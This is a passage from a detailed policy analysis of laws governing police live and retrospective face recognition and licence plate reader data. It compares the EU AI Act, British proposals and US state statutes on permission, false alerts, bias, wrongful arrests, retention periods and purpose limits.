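Before using an exception, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Registration can wait in an urgent case, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a copy of the legal text. The police must also get permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. If it is impossible to ask first, they may start but must request permission within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. Deletion is a weak remedy for a short operation because it does not undo arrests. The police could run cameras at a station for an afternoon and arrest three people before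 a judge has read the request.

Police in a member state may not use live face recognition in public until that state passes its own law allowing one or more of the exceptions. Its parliament must choose which exceptions to adopt, which of the listed offences to include and which authority will approve each use. It may also set stricter rules than the act.

Critics think the ban is much weaker than it looks. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing". Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises Britain not to copy the act because its safeguards are vague and police can get round them. The exceptions are broad, but outside terrorism cases police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. It would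 be very hard to fit London's practice into that rule, because police there compare shoppers with a long list of people wanted for many kinds of offences.

Washington State's 2020 statute generally requires agencies to get a warrant before using face recognition for ongoing surveillance, live identification or persistent tracking, except in emergencies. Maryland's 2024 law forbids police to use it for live identification. Maryland's rule is easier to enforce because it has no exceptions for officers to stretch, but police cannot use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child, even with a judge's permission.

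### Retrospective searches and serious-crime lists

Police who may not scan a crowd live can often record it and search the faces later. The AI Act's rule for these later searches, Article 26(10), is much more permissive than its live ban. Police who use retrospective face recognition in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime must request permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

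That exception covers the most common kind of search. A detective who has footage of a man breaking a shop window may run his face through a database without permission. She needs permission later, when she knows who he is and wants to find him in a week of station footage. Requiring it then makes some sense, because finding a known person across many cameras can reveal his movements. But the software is most likely to pick out an innocent stranger in the first search, which nobody outside the police has to check.

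The approval requirement is also weaker for retrospective use. Live use needs approval from a judge or an "independent" administrative authority. For retrospective use, an administrative authority is enough if its decision is binding and a court can review it, and the word "independent" does not appear. Police must still link every search to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat or a specific missing person, document each use and file annual reports. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally "based solely" on the output.

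These retrospective rules do not yet apply. They are among the act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27 and moved the date for law enforcement to December 2, 2027. This also delays the Article 14 requirement that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

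The postponement did not cover the ban on live identification or the requirement for prior permission. The duty to assess the effect on rights probably still applies too, because Article 5 imposes it directly, although that article refers to a postponed one for the details. Until December 2027, limits on retrospective searches come mainly from national law and the EU's data protection directive for police, which allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

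Some American states limit retrospective searches by the seriousness of the crime. Maine's 2021 law, among the strictest, bars police from running the software themselves. They may ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI for a search if they have probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the image committed a serious crime. Separate provisions cover identifying missing or dead people. Maryland lists the crimes, most of them violent, for which police may run a search.

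Limiting face searches to a list of serious crimes protects people by reducing the number of searches, whereas a rule requiring permission protects them only when someone refuses it. The disadvantage of a list is that it excludes victims of lesser crimes. A shopkeeper with an excellent picture of the man who stole from the till will not get a face search, even though it might take five minutes. Legislators also tend to add offences to a list after each notorious case, and are less likely to remove any.

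### Britain's rules of use

The British Parliament has never passed a statute specifically on police face recognition, and *Bridges*, the 2020 case about live scanning in Cardiff, did not require one. The Court of Appeal found that the rules left too much to officers' discretion and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. But the court accepted that scanning Edward Bridges had been proportionate, so the police could fix most of the problems it found by writing better policies. The College of Policing, the professional body for officers in England and Wales, published national guidance in 2022.

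In 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the London Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after a false alert, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports a total of more than 2,100 arrests by the force. After that ruling, a police force can make live scanning lawful with a policy it wrote itself.

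The government consulted on a statute between December 4, 2025 and February 12, 2026. Campaigners and academics disagreed about how strict it should be. In its response, Liberty, a civil liberties group, asked for a model inspired by the EU's act, in which legislation would list a few legitimate purposes and the most intrusive uses would need independent permission. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, proposed graduated permission, in which senior officers would continue to approve ordinary deployments and those needing closer scrutiny would also need an independent body's approval. His approach would take less police time, but its effect would depend heavily on who decided which deployments were ordinary.

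On November 4, 2026, the Home Office set out its plans for the statute, including a new independent body to monitor police and enforce the rules. The body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The statute would require independent bias tests and limit police to "intelligence led" and proportionate use, when officers believe wanted people could be in an area.

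That last test is very weak if Parliament adopts it as announced, because in a city of nine million, wanted people could be near almost any railway station on any day. A stricter version would require officers to record why they expected particular people on the list to pass a particular place. The plan also has no public list of qualifying offences like the EU's, although ministers could still add one.

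In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be, and which safeguards would be in the statute rather than in a code of practice. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when the commissioner published the statement on November 17. Three days later, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a Met trial in which 100 officers can scan people's faces on the street with handheld devices. Live use is growing in Britain while the law is still being written, whereas an EU country must have a law in place before live use can begin.

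Police defend this approach by citing arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests after live alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls. For the calendar year 2025, South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces, or about one for every 3,500 faces scanned. Cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London, led to another 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap.

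These numbers are substantial, and the arrest of a rape suspect who had avoided the police for years is a real gain. But like the Essex figures, the numbers do not show how many suspects officers would have caught anyway. The Met also reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% against the previous year, but without a comparison area, that figure does not show whether face recognition caused the fall. San Francisco's claims about car crime have the same weakness.

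Even a correct alert may not justify a stop. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. The other 79 were apparently allowed to be there. More accurate software cannot settle whether police should stop people like them, because that depends on who belongs on a watchlist.

### How many alerts are false

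As with plate readers, the share of alerts that are wrong depends partly on how rare wanted people are among those who pass. Suppose that N people pass and w of them are on the watchlist. The system detects a share d of those w people and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. Then:

true alerts = w × d

false alerts = (N − w) × f

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. A system that detects 90% of the people on the list and produces one false alert per 10,000 other people would give 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts and 99,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 10 false ones. Slightly more than half of the people it flags would be innocent, despite the low false alert rate.

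A 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that the live face recognition software used by the Met and South Wales Police gave more false alerts with longer watchlists. At a threshold of 0.6, the software detected 89% of the people it should have found. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000.

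The table applies these results to the same crowd of 100,000. The last two rows use the false-alert rate the Met reports from street use, about one in 300,000, and an assumed detection rate of 70%. Nobody knows the true detection rate on the street, because there is no record of the wanted people the cameras miss.

| Settings | Wanted people who pass | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
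|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| List of 10,000, threshold 0.6 | 10 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 35% |
| List of 1,000 that keeps all ten | 10 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 84% |
| List of 1,000 that keeps one of the ten | 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 35% |
| Met's false-alert rate, 70% detection | 10 | 7 | 0.3 | 95% |
| The same, with no wanted people | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |

Shortening a police watchlist makes alerts more reliable only if police keep the people who are likely to be in the area. Removing names at random cuts true and false alerts in the same proportion, so each remaining alert is no more reliable. This is a practical reason, apart from privacy, for a statute to require grounds for expecting each listed person to be in the area.

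A higher threshold makes alerts more reliable. The Met sets its threshold above 0.6, which probably explains much of the gap between the laboratory's false-alert rate and the Met's. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Met's rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten false alerts in a year in which the force made 962 arrests.

A trial at London railway stations shows how much results depend on the setting. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false-alert rate was nearly the same as the Met's. In Croydon, 470,000 scans produced one false alert alongside the 173 arrests, as Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera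 pilot* reports. A law that set only a maximum false-alert rate would have permitted both operations.

Small numbers can also make a system look perfect. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Even with no false alerts in 180,000 scans, the true rate of false alerts could be as high as about one in 60,000 (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of scans). The claim also doesn't account for wanted people the system may have missed.

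Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. By the usual 95% standard, that result is consistent with false alerts falling on passers-by at random only if at least 44% of the people scanned were Black. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, although the share may be much higher where police put the cameras. The watchlist could also cause the imbalance, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. If Black people are overrepresented on the list, Black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone on it.

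Evidence of bias is clearer for the retrospective software on Britain's Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at one setting, searches falsely returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of those lost matches would have been useful leads for the police, but others would have been innocent people, who bear the harm of a false match. The Home Office says it has tested a replacement without bias, which forces can introduce from 2027.

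This is a good reason for a statute to require an outside body to set the threshold, or at least to approve any reduction. NIST, the American standards institute, has tested face recognition software from many developers for years. Its 2019 study found that false matches between two photographs were often 10 to 100 times as common for some ethnic groups as for others, but that the gap was much smaller in the best programs. A law can therefore require police to use a program with similar false match rates across ethnic groups.

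The low false-alert rates in London weaken the argument that live face recognition should be banned because it is inaccurate, but not the argument that it deters people from protesting. If anything, protesters have more reason to fear a system that reliably recognises them.

### Wrongful arrests, and rules against relying on a match alone

The best-known wrongful arrests from face matches in the United States followed retrospective searches, so a ban on live use would not have prevented them. An officer who gets a live alert is standing near the person and can compare the faces, ask for a name and let the person go. In a retrospective search, a detective chooses from a ranked list of strangers, and if the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is the person who looks most like him. The larger the database, the closer that resemblance is likely to be. Other officers may make the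 arrest weeks later and far away.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts over a dozen wrongful arrests involving face recognition in recent years. The true number is probably higher, since defendants may never learn that police used the software. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his young daughters, for a watch theft he had not committed. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four small children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for fraud. She spent about six months in jail and is now suing for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without supporting evidence (McConvey,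 *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

Legislatures have mostly responded by forbidding officers to arrest someone on a match alone. Washington State, Maine and Maryland have versions of this rule, and the EU will have one when Article 26(10) takes effect. The US Constitution may already forbid such arrests. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud on a match alone. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that usually protects officers where the law is unclear.

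According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy treated matches only as leads. If so, the detective ignored an existing rule. A statute with a penalty would give officers a stronger reason to comply. A more basic problem is that the usual rule bars an arrest only when a match is the "sole" ground for it, so officers can satisfy the rule with almost any additional fact.

In Williams's case, police also put his photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video picked him out. But software that searches for lookalikes will produce someone whom a witness might mistake for the thief. In the Fargo case, the local broadcaster WDAY reported that a detective had compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and noted similar features, build and hair. That comparison only repeated what the software had done. The EU's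 requirement for two people to confirm each match has the same weakness, because both will compare the same two similar faces.

Detroit agreed to a better rule in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest someone based only on a match followed by a line-up, and they need independent evidence before putting a matched person in a line-up. A statute could define independent evidence as facts that connect the person with the crime and do not come from comparing faces. A bank card used at the scene, phone records or stolen goods would qualify, but living in the same city would not.

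Virginia instead bars police from using a match in a sworn statement to establish probable cause, so they have to justify the warrant entirely with other evidence. But a judge may then never learn that the investigation began with a face recognition match, and so may not ask how the line-up came about. Meredith had a similar concern in Kentucky, where he saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had given a "full picture" of how he had settled on Osorio. A law can avoid this problem by denying the match any weight as evidence but requiring police to disclose it, along with the quality of the image, the other candidates and anything that points away from the suspect.

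A list limited to violent crime would have stopped the cases against Williams, Lipps and Osorio earlier, because all three were suspects in property or fraud cases. It would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. The police had a face recognition match and the victim had picked her from a line-up, but the victim had not described a visibly pregnant woman.

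An independent-evidence rule causes delay, and sometimes leaves a guilty person free because police find no evidence beyond a good photograph. Police can still use the match to decide whose whereabouts to check. In Osorio's case, that check would have been enough to rule him out, since prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

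## Setting how long records may be kept

A retention period is the longest time an agency may keep a record before deleting it. Deletion protects people in a way that limits on access cannot, because nobody can search a deleted record, including an officer who gives a false reason, a hacker or a later government with other purposes. Campbell reports that Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union made this argument to state lawmakers in November 2026. But detectives cannot search deleted records either, so the period a legislature picks also determines how many older crimes police must investigate without plate data.

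### From three minutes to eighteen months

New Hampshire has the shortest period. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police may not transmit plate readings anywhere and must destroy them beyond recovery within three minutes. Police may keep a reading if the alert led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or found a vehicle named in a missing-person or wanted broadcast, but only until the courts finish with the case. The three-minute limit still applies to readings that triggered an alert but led to none of these outcomes.

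In May 2026 the governor signed a bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026), that cancelled the law's repeal, so the note in the printed statute that the law will lapse on January 1, 2027 is out of date. A 2024 bill, whose text appears in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *SB428 (2024) Detail* (2024), would have raised the retention limit from three minutes to 180 days, but it did not become law.

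The three-minute rule does not cover a camera on a pole, because the New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* defines a plate reader as a device mounted on a vehicle and attended by an officer. Ebrahimi (2026), in *A crowdsourced map flagged Flock cameras in the Upper Valley*, quotes the town manager of Hanover as saying that state law strictly limits how towns can use plate readers. But a state that copied the rule with its definition would not regulate the fixed cameras that make up most of a network like Norfolk's.

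The ACLU's model bill for state legislators sets a 48-hour limit on keeping plate reader records. The February 2026 version lets government bodies use plate readers only to check plates against hot lists, manage parking, control entry to secured areas and collect tolls. It also limits data sharing, requires annual reports, keeps unlawfully obtained data out of court and lets injured people sue. At the November hearing, civil liberties groups asked New York's legislature for the same limit. The state attorney general's office supported a limit but did not say how long it should be.

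Washington and Virginia both set a 21-day limit on police license plate reader records. For uses outside policing, the Washington State Legislature set limits of 30 days for traffic studies, six months for enforcing rules on commercial vehicles, and 12 hours after the end of any parking dispute. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* starts the 21 days at capture and requires that the records then be destroyed so that neither the vendor nor the police can recover them.

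Vermont's current statute allows license plate readings to be kept for 18 months. Since 2016, the state's analysts have needed a warrant or court order to release a reading more than six months old. This rule keeps old readings available for a murder inquiry but makes casual searches of them harder. It protects drivers less than deletion would, because the records still exist and a later legislature could drop the requirement.

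Flock shortened its standard retention period from 30 days to seven in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026), the company's chief executive, calls seven days a recommended default. Langley says existing customers may keep their current periods and every community may choose a different one. Flock has told its private customers that the new default applies only to new police customers. The announcement therefore did not delete any records from existing networks.

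The Institute for Justice (2026) dismissed the changes as "window dressing" because police departments still decide how long to keep records. That is a little harsh, since many new customers will probably keep the software's default period. But a company can just as easily lengthen the default again.

### What each period reveals

If cameras record a car r times a day and the agency deletes readings after T days, the system holds about r × T readings of that car at any time. Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, so r was about 3.5 per day.

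The number of sightings does not show by itself whether police could recognise a habit. Suppose a driver goes to the same meeting every week, and a camera near the hall photographs the car on half of those trips. One photograph could record a wrong turn, so an officer would want at least two. If the period contains k weekly visits, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being photographed, the chance that at least two are on file is:

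1 − (k + 1) / 2ᵏ

The last column of the table applies this formula. The meeting and the camera are invented, while the sightings use the Norfolk rate.

| Retention period | Where it comes from | Sightings of Schmidt's car on file | Chance that a weekly visit appears at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | Almost always none | 0% |
| 48 hours | ACLU model bill | 7 | 0% |
| 7 days | Flock's new default | 24 | 0% |
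| 21 days | Washington and Virginia | 73 | 50% |
| 30 days | Flock's old default | 104 | 69% |
| 60 days | California's vetoed 2025 bill | 208 | 96% |
| 18 months | Vermont | About 1,900 | Nearly 100% |

Seven sightings of a car over two days show a few trips but usually no pattern, though even one sighting may reveal a visit to a clinic. The Chinese plate-reader study suggests that seven may also be enough to single out the car without its plate number.

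A week of records is long enough to show a daily routine, such as a commute that roughly locates a person's home and workplace. With 73 sightings over three weeks, police can start to see weekly habits such as worship, therapy or regular visits to a friend's street. Keeping records for 30 days instead of 21 adds 31 sightings but few new kinds of information. Over Vermont's 18-month retention period, records could show a change of job, the end of a relationship or a whole course of medical treatment.

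These totals depend on the number of cameras as well as the number of days. If Norfolk doubled its network and the new cameras recorded Schmidt as often as the old ones, a 21-day limit would allow about 146 sightings of his car. A legislature that sets a period in days should therefore review it as networks grow.

### How old are the records that police use?

Albany County's sheriff objected even to a one-month limit because tips can arrive late. He is surely right about some cases, but a legislator needs to know how many. That depends on how old the records are when police ask for them, and hardly any agency has published those figures.

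Vermont is an exception. Its police had to request older readings from a state intelligence centre, where staff later reviewed the request forms. The Vermont Department of Public Safety's *2015 Annual Report to the Vermont Senate and House Committees* gives the average age of the requested readings as 79.7 days for 2014 and 58.7 days for 2015, when the centre handled 99 such requests. At first sight, these averages suggest that a 21-day limit would block most searches.

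These figures probably overstate the age of the records police need. The centre measured age from the request back to the first day of the period searched, so a search covering several weeks counted as old even if the useful reading was recent. Police departments could also search their own readings from the past seven days without sending a historical query to the centre, and the average excludes those searches. In 2015, the centre released information within the state only 31 times, from 184 requests of all kinds.

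An average is also a poor guide when a few searches go back a long way. If nine detectives ask for readings three days old and a tenth asks for one 500 days old, the average is 53 days, yet a one-week limit would affect only the tenth. The Vermont figures could fit a distribution like that, or one in which most searches went back two months.

Flock's data point towards much shorter periods. Langley's announcement says that more than 90% of searches "without a full plate" are done within a week. The ACLU (2026) quotes another Flock statement from the same day, which gives roughly 90% for "all searches". An officer who searches without a full plate is usually looking for an unknown car soon after a crime, whereas one who already has the plate may want to go back as far as the system allows. If the narrower statement is accurate, the 90% figure leaves out the searches most likely to be used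 to reconstruct someone's movements.

Flock's figure is biased in the opposite direction from Vermont's, because many of its customers kept data for only 30 days and officers could not find older records. It also counts searches rather than solved cases. Most searches probably produce nothing useful, as in San Diego, so the ages of the records used in successful searches could be distributed very differently from those in the rest.

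A legislator with better data would start from the cases that police solved with a stored reading. For each case, the agency would record how old the reading was when someone first asked for it. If F(T) is the share of those readings that were at most T days old at that point, a limit of T days would have kept police from solving n × (1 − F(T)) of the n cases this way. The next table applies this formula to 50 invented cases.

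| Limit | Cases lost out of 50 | Cases saved compared with the limit above | Cases saved per extra day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 22 | | |
| 7 days | 10 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 21 days | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 60 days | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |

Every extra day of keeping records adds about 3.5 sightings of a car like Schmidt's and a similar number for other regular drivers, while the number of cases saved per day falls. The legislature can set the limit where another day no longer seems worth it. That judgment should also depend on how serious the cases are. If both cases that needed more than 60 days were murders, some legislators would accept a longer period.

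Agencies need an easy way to collect the data that reporting laws require. Vermont's 2016 amendments required the state to report the average age of requested records, the results of every alert, and a summary of each investigation that the readings helped. The Vermont Department of Public Safety's *2016 Annual Report to the Vermont Senate and House Committees* warned that the software could not track enforcement actions. In June 2017 the state police stopped using plate readers in their vehicles because they could not collect some of the required data, according to the department's *2019 Annual Report to the Vermont Senate and House Committees*. By 2019 the number of stored readings in the state had fallen by 95%.

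Software can calculate the age of a record automatically from the date of the search and the date of each reading it returns. Officers would only have to add whether the reading helped. Washington's new annual reports need not include either. The state's act also allows agencies to use the logged search terms "solely for auditing purposes", so a legislator who wanted these statistics should expressly permit agencies to compile them.

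### Deleting non-hits and preserving records on request

A law can set different retention periods for different plate readings. New Hampshire requires non-hits to be deleted within three minutes but lets police keep hits that prove useful. This preserves nearly all the value of instant alerts, but police cannot solve cases that depend on searching past non-hits. The law also lets police use readers to find vehicles near a recent crime, but the three-minute limit means this will rarely work unless a patrol car is already there.

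A rule that lets police keep every hot-list match protects people less when the lists are long. If police could list any plate they were curious about and keep every match, they could build a location history for that car even if they deleted everyone else's records. New Hampshire avoids this by letting police keep a record only if it led to a result such as an arrest, or matched a wanted or missing-person broadcast.

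The other approach combines a short period with preservation requests, which are demands to keep particular records past the deadline while someone seeks a court order. Section 4 of the ACLU bill sets out a procedure. Suppose someone is shot at a junction at 8 p.m. on Monday. The readings from the nearest camera will expire at 8 p.m. on Wednesday, so before then a detective has to send the agency that runs the camera a written, sworn statement. It must specify:

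- the cameras or the plate whose readings the agency should keep;
- the dates and times they cover; and
- that the detective will seek a court order within seven days of sending the request.

The agency must then preserve those readings. The detective has seven days to apply for a court order, which the court grants if specific facts show probable cause to believe that the data are relevant and material to an ongoing felony or missing-person case. If the detective misses that deadline or the court refuses, the detective must tell the agency within 24 hours, and the agency must destroy the readings immediately. A criminal defendant can use the same procedure, for example to preserve a reading that supports an alibi.

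With a procedure like this, police only need to learn of a crime and know roughly which cameras to ask about before the deadline, rather than solve it by then. The relevant delay is therefore the time between the crime and the report, which is often much shorter than the time it takes to find a suspect. A detective who takes six months to develop a lead in the shooting can still use Monday's readings if a court has ordered the agency to keep them.

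A 48-hour limit is very short for crimes that are reported late for ordinary reasons. If burglars enter a house on Friday night and the family returns on Monday morning, the readings will already have been deleted. Seven days would cover that case, and 21 days would cover a two-week holiday. None of these periods helps when a child reports abuse a year later or a walker finds a body after the winter. Defendants have a similar problem, because the police may charge someone long after the readings that could clear them have been deleted.

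The ACLU procedure also leaves gaps in privacy protection. The first step requires no facts about the crime and no judge's approval. The bill does not limit how many cameras a request may cover or set a deadline for the court's decision. Police could extend retention from 48 hours to nine days by submitting sworn requests that cover the whole city, although an officer who never intended to seek an order would be lying under oath. A legislature could fix these problems by requiring a short statement of why each camera is relevant and by setting a date on which preservation ends unless a judge extends it.

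Under the bill, the order is available only for felonies and missing persons, so it can't be used for minor offences. Washington's exception for warrants and subpoenas also covers gross misdemeanours, the most serious offences below a felony. Washington's act requires agencies to report how many preservation requests they receive, but it doesn't set out how to make a request or what an agency must do with one. In Vermont, a court may extend the 18-month retention period by up to 90 days at a time if the agency submits an affidavit naming the cameras or plate and the dates.

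### How records outlive the deadline

Retention limits need exceptions for evidence, because prosecutors cannot use data that police had to delete before trial. But broad exceptions can make the limits ineffective. Virginia requires police to keep data that are "part of an ongoing investigation" until the investigation or case ends. An unsolved murder may stay open for decades, and the statute does not define which readings are part of an investigation. If every result of a search counts, one query like the one in *Martin* could preserve thousands of readings of cars unconnected to the crime.

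Flock's new "Evidence Mode" raises the same problem. Langley describes it as a tool for detectives to preserve "specific" data for an active investigation. The statement the ACLU quotes is broader: data is preserved whenever a search is tied to a case number. Flock will also require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026, except in emergencies. If a case code were enough to trigger preservation, the results of nearly every search would be kept past the seven days. The ACLU therefore reserved judgment until it could see how the tool works.

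A loophole in Section 3 of the ACLU's bill lets an agency keep readings, without sending a preservation request or asking a judge, for as long as it needs them as evidence of listed conduct, which includes driving an uninsured car. A tighter exception would cover only readings that connect a vehicle to a particular offence, require an officer to record that connection, and require a supervisor to review it every few months.

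Exports are harder to control because the vendor's software cannot delete a spreadsheet on a detective's laptop. Virginia allows police to download data for permitted purposes, so an officer who searched for the same plate every three weeks and saved the results could build a year's location history despite a 21-day limit. Washington requires agencies to log each export, which gives auditors a list of copies to look for, but someone still has to check that the copies have been deleted.

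Partner agencies may also hold copies. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center (2025), a state body, reported storing data for 18 of the 20 agencies with plate-reader servers and retaining 1,010,086,796 readings. If one of those agencies deleted the readings on its own server, the central copy would remain. The deletion deadline therefore needs to run from the moment of capture and bind everyone who receives a copy. Virginia's statute meets both requirements for agencies within the state.

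A local deadline also has no effect on records that others collected. New York City's police do not contribute to the national plate database run by the company Vigilant, but they have access to it, so even with a 48-hour limit on the city's own readings, they could still look up older sightings there. VTDigger reports similar uncertainty in Vermont, where the 2013 law did not make clear whether local police could use Flock's national network. A statute can forbid officers to search for readings older than the state's own limit, wherever they are stored, unless a judge approves.

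Backups can unintentionally extend the retention period. If an agency deletes readings after 21 days but overwrites its backups only every 30 days, some readings will survive for 51 days. Vermont's statute expressly orders the destruction of copies and backups, and Virginia and New Hampshire require that the data be unrecoverable. Washington's act and the ACLU bill do not mention backups, so a vendor could argue that a copy nobody can search does not count as a retained record.

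Audit logs can have the same effect. Virginia keeps its audit trail for two years and defines it to include records of "queries and responses". On a literal reading, the trail could preserve the sightings a search returned, long after the 21-day limit. Washington also keeps its logs for two years, but its definition excludes plate-reader data, and the act forbids investigators to search the logged terms.

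### California's failed bills

California legislators have tried every year since 2022 to tighten the rules on license plate readers, and every bill has failed. Senator Sabrina Cervantes's Senate Bill 274 came closest in 2025. It would have required agencies to delete, within 60 days, scans of plates not on a watch list and to control which employees could see the data, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). Both houses passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, citing concerns about missing-person and cold-case investigations.

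His objection applies to almost any limit. A cold case may be ten years old, so police working on it would lose records under a limit of 60 days, 18 months or five years. The objection is a reason to measure how often old readings solve such cases, but it does not help in choosing between periods. The bill's limit was already almost three times as long as Virginia's.

Cervantes tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 1013, which would have strengthened limits on collecting and sharing plate data. It passed the Senate and appeared to have strong support. On August 31, the last day of the session, the Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguilar-Curry, stopped it before a floor vote, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *California Kills Bill Regulating Flock Cameras Even as Public Rage Grows* (2026). The reason remains unclear. The state sheriffs' association had opposed the bill, arguing that it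 would make the data less useful for solving crimes, finding missing people and clearing the innocent, and it welcomed the bill's defeat.

More than 230 police and sheriff's departments in California use plate readers, according to Cervantes. In the weeks around the bill's defeat, police in Los Angeles and Redwood City and elected officials in El Cerrito and Campbell ended their contracts with Flock. A city can remove its cameras or shorten its retention period, but its residents still pass cameras in neighboring towns, which may keep records for longer.

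## Restricting purposes, sharing and purchase of data

A town that deletes its license plate readings after 21 days still holds a record of drivers' movements over the past three weeks. How much that matters to drivers depends on why police may search the readings and who else can search them.

### How a purpose limit works

Under Washington State's plate-reader act, police may compare plates with certain official databases or look for a vehicle that is stolen, linked to a missing or endangered person, registered to someone wanted on a warrant for a felony or gross misdemeanour, or involved in such a crime. Section 4 forbids agencies to use the readings for anything else. Without that rule, a city could collect readings to find stolen cars and later use them to check whether an employee on sick leave had stayed at home.

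A closed list of permitted purposes also prohibits uses that nobody has thought of yet, because any use not on the list is illegal. But it excludes some useful searches. In Washington, a driver who hits an unattended car and leaves commits only a simple misdemeanour, so police may not search camera data for the driver on that ground alone.

Washington's offence threshold is still low. It covers gross misdemeanours such as thefts of goods worth a few dollars, so police may search for a shoplifter's car. The ACLU's model bill requires a felony, but it also lets police look for cars that are unregistered, uninsured or overdue for inspection. Under it, police could check every passing car for lapsed insurance but could not look for one used in a minor theft. Washington also lets police compare plates with the licensing department's records without any offence threshold, which apparently allows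 a camera to flag an expired registration.

Both texts leave much of the decision to the police. In Washington, an officer may search for a plate after determining that it is "relevant and material" to a listed kind of investigation. No supervisor or judge has to agree. The officer must log a specific purpose, the type of offence and a case number, but not the facts that connect the car to the offence.

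These rules might have blocked the Oklahoma deputy's search in *Kyle*, because the reason he entered, "traffic violation", usually means an offence too minor for Washington's list. The search would have gone through if he had entered "drug trafficking". Self-certification therefore restrains officers who are honest about their reasons and gives auditors a statement to check against the case file, but an officer willing to enter a false reason can still search for anyone.

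A legislature could strengthen the determination without involving a judge by requiring one sentence of facts, such as "witness saw this car leave the burglary", and requiring software to reject offences that are not on the list. Both would take an officer less than a minute. The software check would stop mistakes, and the sentence would make a false entry easier to disprove.

### Forbidden purposes

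Washington's act also bars agencies from using plate readers for immigration investigation or enforcement, for purposes related to protected health care (defined in state law as reproductive and gender-affirming care), or to track or monitor activity protected by the state constitution and the First Amendment. The ACLU's bill has no list of prohibited purposes.

An express ban on certain purposes is useful even when a closed list already omits them, because the list depends on the word "felony", and what counts as a felony varies. Providing an abortion is a felony in Texas and lawful in Washington. Deportation is mostly a civil matter, but re-entering the United States after deportation can be a federal felony. An express ban settles these cases without an argument about whose criminal law applies.

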